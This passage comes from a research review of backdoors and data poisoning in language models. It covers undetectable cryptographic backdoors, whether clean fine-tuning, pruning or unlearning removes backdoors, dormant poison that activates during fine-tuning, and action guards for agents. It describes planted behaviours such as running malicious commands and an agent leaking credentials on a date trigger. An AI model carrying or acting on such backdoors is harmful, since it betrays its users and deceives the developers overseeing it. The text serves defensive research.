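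The second construction withstands even full inspection. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that transforms the input using a large set of random numbers and then trains a simple classifier on the result. The company runs this procedure faithfully on the bank's own data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers, the bank could not detect the pattern without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of randomly chosen features.

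Both constructions work only if the attacker controls the training or the finished model. The stronger guarantee has been proved only for these simple types of model, and it fails if the bank supplies the random numbers and verifies the training. Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoors planted by poisoned data probably can't be undetectable in this sense.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports that view with a proof for attackers who can act only through labels. If $m$ labelled examples are enough to teach a model when to misbehave, a defender with $m$ similar examples can run the same training and use the resulting model to recognise triggers, with an error no larger than the attacker's. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too complicated for such a defender to learn.

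In experiments with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, attackers planted a simple secret rule with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule was designed to be hard to learn, both did no better than guessing. Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender already has representative triggered inputs, which defenders usually lack. The proof also excludes attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs, as in *Poison Frogs*.

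The impossibility result is therefore a strong reason to distrust a model from a dishonest trainer, however many tests it passes, but it gives little reason to stop scanning for the backdoors that web authors and annotators can plant.

### Why further training removes some backdoors

If a developer can't find a backdoor, clean training might still erase it. The three best-known results seem to disagree on this.

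| Study | Poison entered in | Planted behaviour | Later clean training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Fine-tuning | Insecure code, hostile sentence | SFT, reinforcement learning, adversarial training | Backdoor persisted |
| Sanderson and colleagues | SFT | Obeying harmful requests | DPO or PPO | Success fell from over 90% to nearly 0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Running a malicious command | SFT, DPO and RLVR | 92.7% of prompts succeeded at least once in 32 tries |

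Part of the explanation is what the clean examples teach. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) considers the strength of the backdoor and the direction of the clean updates separately. If $L_b$ is the loss on the planted behaviour, $g_b$ its gradient and $g_c$ the gradient of the clean data, one small training step changes the loss to about

$$L_b - \eta\; g_b^\top g_c$$

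The loss rises and the backdoor weakens when the two gradients point in opposite directions, but the backdoor doesn't change when they are at right angles.

The preference data that Sanderson and colleagues used contains harmful requests and rewards the safer answer, so it trains the model directly against a backdoor that makes it obey such requests. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the clean tasks provided no training signal to remove a command that the model wrote only after the trigger. Tests by Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, fit this explanation. The researchers took three models that already had *Sleeper Agents*-style backdoors and fine-tuned them on ordinary mathematics problems. Attack success rose from 63.0% to 67.5% in one model and from 61.5% to 74.5% in another, and fell from 67.0%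 to 63.5% in the third.

The table makes the stage at which poison enters look more important than it is, because the form of the poison can matter more. Hu and colleagues' imitation chat transcripts also entered during pretraining, but after the same clean training the attack succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts.

How researchers count successes also matters. A backdoor that works on 1% of single tries would succeed at least once in 32 independent tries on about 28% of prompts. Researchers could therefore report the same backdoor as nearly gone or as a serious threat, depending on whether they count single tries or any success in 32. This can't explain the whole gap, since Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor still worked on about half of single tries.

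A success rate near zero also doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. Sanderson and colleagues found that poison in a second stage restored the suppressed behaviour, even in amounts that had little effect on their own.

In adversarial training, the developer searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. This can make a backdoor harder to detect, as Bullwinkel and colleagues say it did in *Sleeper Agents*. The training may have taught the models to respond only to the exact trigger, and a backdoor is easier for a scanner to find when similar text also activates it. A developer should therefore scan a model before trying to clean it, and keep a copy of the original weights.

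*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes more encouraging results for a variant that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. This variant improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, but it is not guaranteed to work on other models.

### Pruning and unlearning

Pruning deletes parts of a network in the hope that the backdoor occupies only a small part of it, while general ability is spread over a large part. Hughes and colleagues tested pruning on many of their models. The table shows the averages. They measured general knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

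| Backdoor | What they removed | Attack success rate | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops refusing | Nothing | 21% | About 58% |
| Stops refusing | Half the attention heads | 10% | 43–45% |
| Stops refusing | Half the MLP layers | 7% | 43–45% |
| Stops refusing | Half of all individual weights | 2% | 30% |
| Turns negative | Nothing | 46% | 58% |
| Turns negative | Half the heads or layers | 26% | 44% |
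| Turns negative | 90% of the network | 61–81% | 24% |

Few developers would accept that loss of ability. At the highest level of pruning, the negative-sentiment backdoor became stronger while the model lost all its knowledge. But the judge checked only for strongly negative text, so some of the increase could come from a broken model's output.

Unlearning is more precise, but the developer must already know what the poison is. One method trains the model to make the poisoned answers less likely, and another pairs the trigger with correct answers. Results vary between models. In the language-switching tests by Souly and colleagues, a little training against the planted behaviour almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia but only weakened it in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

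Unlearning can also fail because the developer knows only part of the poison. If an investigation finds 100 of 250 planted documents, the remaining 150 may be enough to keep the backdoor working. The trigger may also be broader than the documents suggest. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, a backdoor tied to Joe Biden responded to the names of other US presidents up to 97% of the time. After unlearning, a developer should test such variants as well as the original trigger.

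### Poison that wakes up during fine-tuning

In dormant poisoning, a downloaded model behaves safely until its new owner fine-tunes it on harmless data. Before releasing the model, the attacker repeatedly simulates this fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the harmful behaviour appears afterwards. The prompt needs no trigger, so a scan for triggers before fine-tuning would find nothing.

The defence that Lee and colleagues published in October 2026 uses the model's own good behaviour against the attack. Before fine-tuning, the developer gives the model 50 harmful prompts and records its refusals. The model also writes a harmless version of each prompt. At every training step, the developer calculates where the next update would take the weights, $\theta'$, and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

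$$\frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max\big(0,\, \ell_i(\theta') - \ell_i(\theta_0)\big) + \max\big(0,\, \tilde\ell_i(\theta_0) - \tilde\ell_i(\theta')\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the released model, $\ell_i$ is the loss of the recorded refusal after the harmful prompt, and $\tilde\ell_i$ is the loss of the same refusal after the harmless version. The first term has an effect only if the model is becoming less likely to refuse harmful prompts, and the second only if it is becoming more likely to refuse harmless ones. The table shows results after fine-tuning on mathematics.

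| Model | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | After, no defence | After, with defence | Harmless prompts refused, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0% | 92.5% | 1.0% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 61.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.0% | 82.5% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

Mathematics scores stayed within two points of the scores without a defence. Mixing safe answers into the training data stopped the attack just as well, but the models then refused 20–56% of harmless prompts.

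The defence also worked for agents, though it didn't eliminate harmful actions in every test. On the attack's own test categories, harmful actions by a Granite agent fell from 97.3% to 0%. On a separate benchmark they fell from 83% to 26%, the rate before fine-tuning, so the defence can preserve the released model's safe behaviour but doesn't necessarily improve on it.

It cut the success rate of the *Sleeper Agents*-style backdoors to between 0% and 6%, where ordinary fine-tuning had failed. Those backdoors made models answer harmful requests, and the 50 recorded prompts train the model against that behaviour. A backdoor that inserts insecure code or favours one company would probably survive unless the developer included prompts about it.

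### Limiting the damage

Restricting what an agent may do can stop an attack even if nobody has found the backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor that made an agent send out login credentials when the system date was in 2026, while also completing the user's task. The user would see a normal answer, but the extra action had to pass through the software that carries out the agent's commands. A guard there can inspect each action without access to the weights or training data.

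The simplest guard is a list of permitted actions and network addresses. The backdoor of Hu and colleagues downloads a script from the attacker's server, so it would fail on a machine that can connect only to approved addresses. Temporary credentials for a single task would also limit what an agent can leak. These restrictions are less effective against harm done within permitted work, such as a vulnerability in code the agent was asked to write, so that code needs the same review as code from an untrusted contractor.

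If a developer confirms a backdoor and can't remove it reliably, the safest remedy is to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the poison entered. The developer has to use logs and data records to establish when that happened, because a poisoned checkpoint can still behave normally. The gibberish backdoor appeared only after a model had seen a little over 100 poisoned documents, so a checkpoint that had seen 90 would have passed a test that included the trigger. The developer must also remove the poison from the remaining data, or the new run will learn the same backdoor. If the poison was spread through the pretraining data, the developer may have to start again from random weights.
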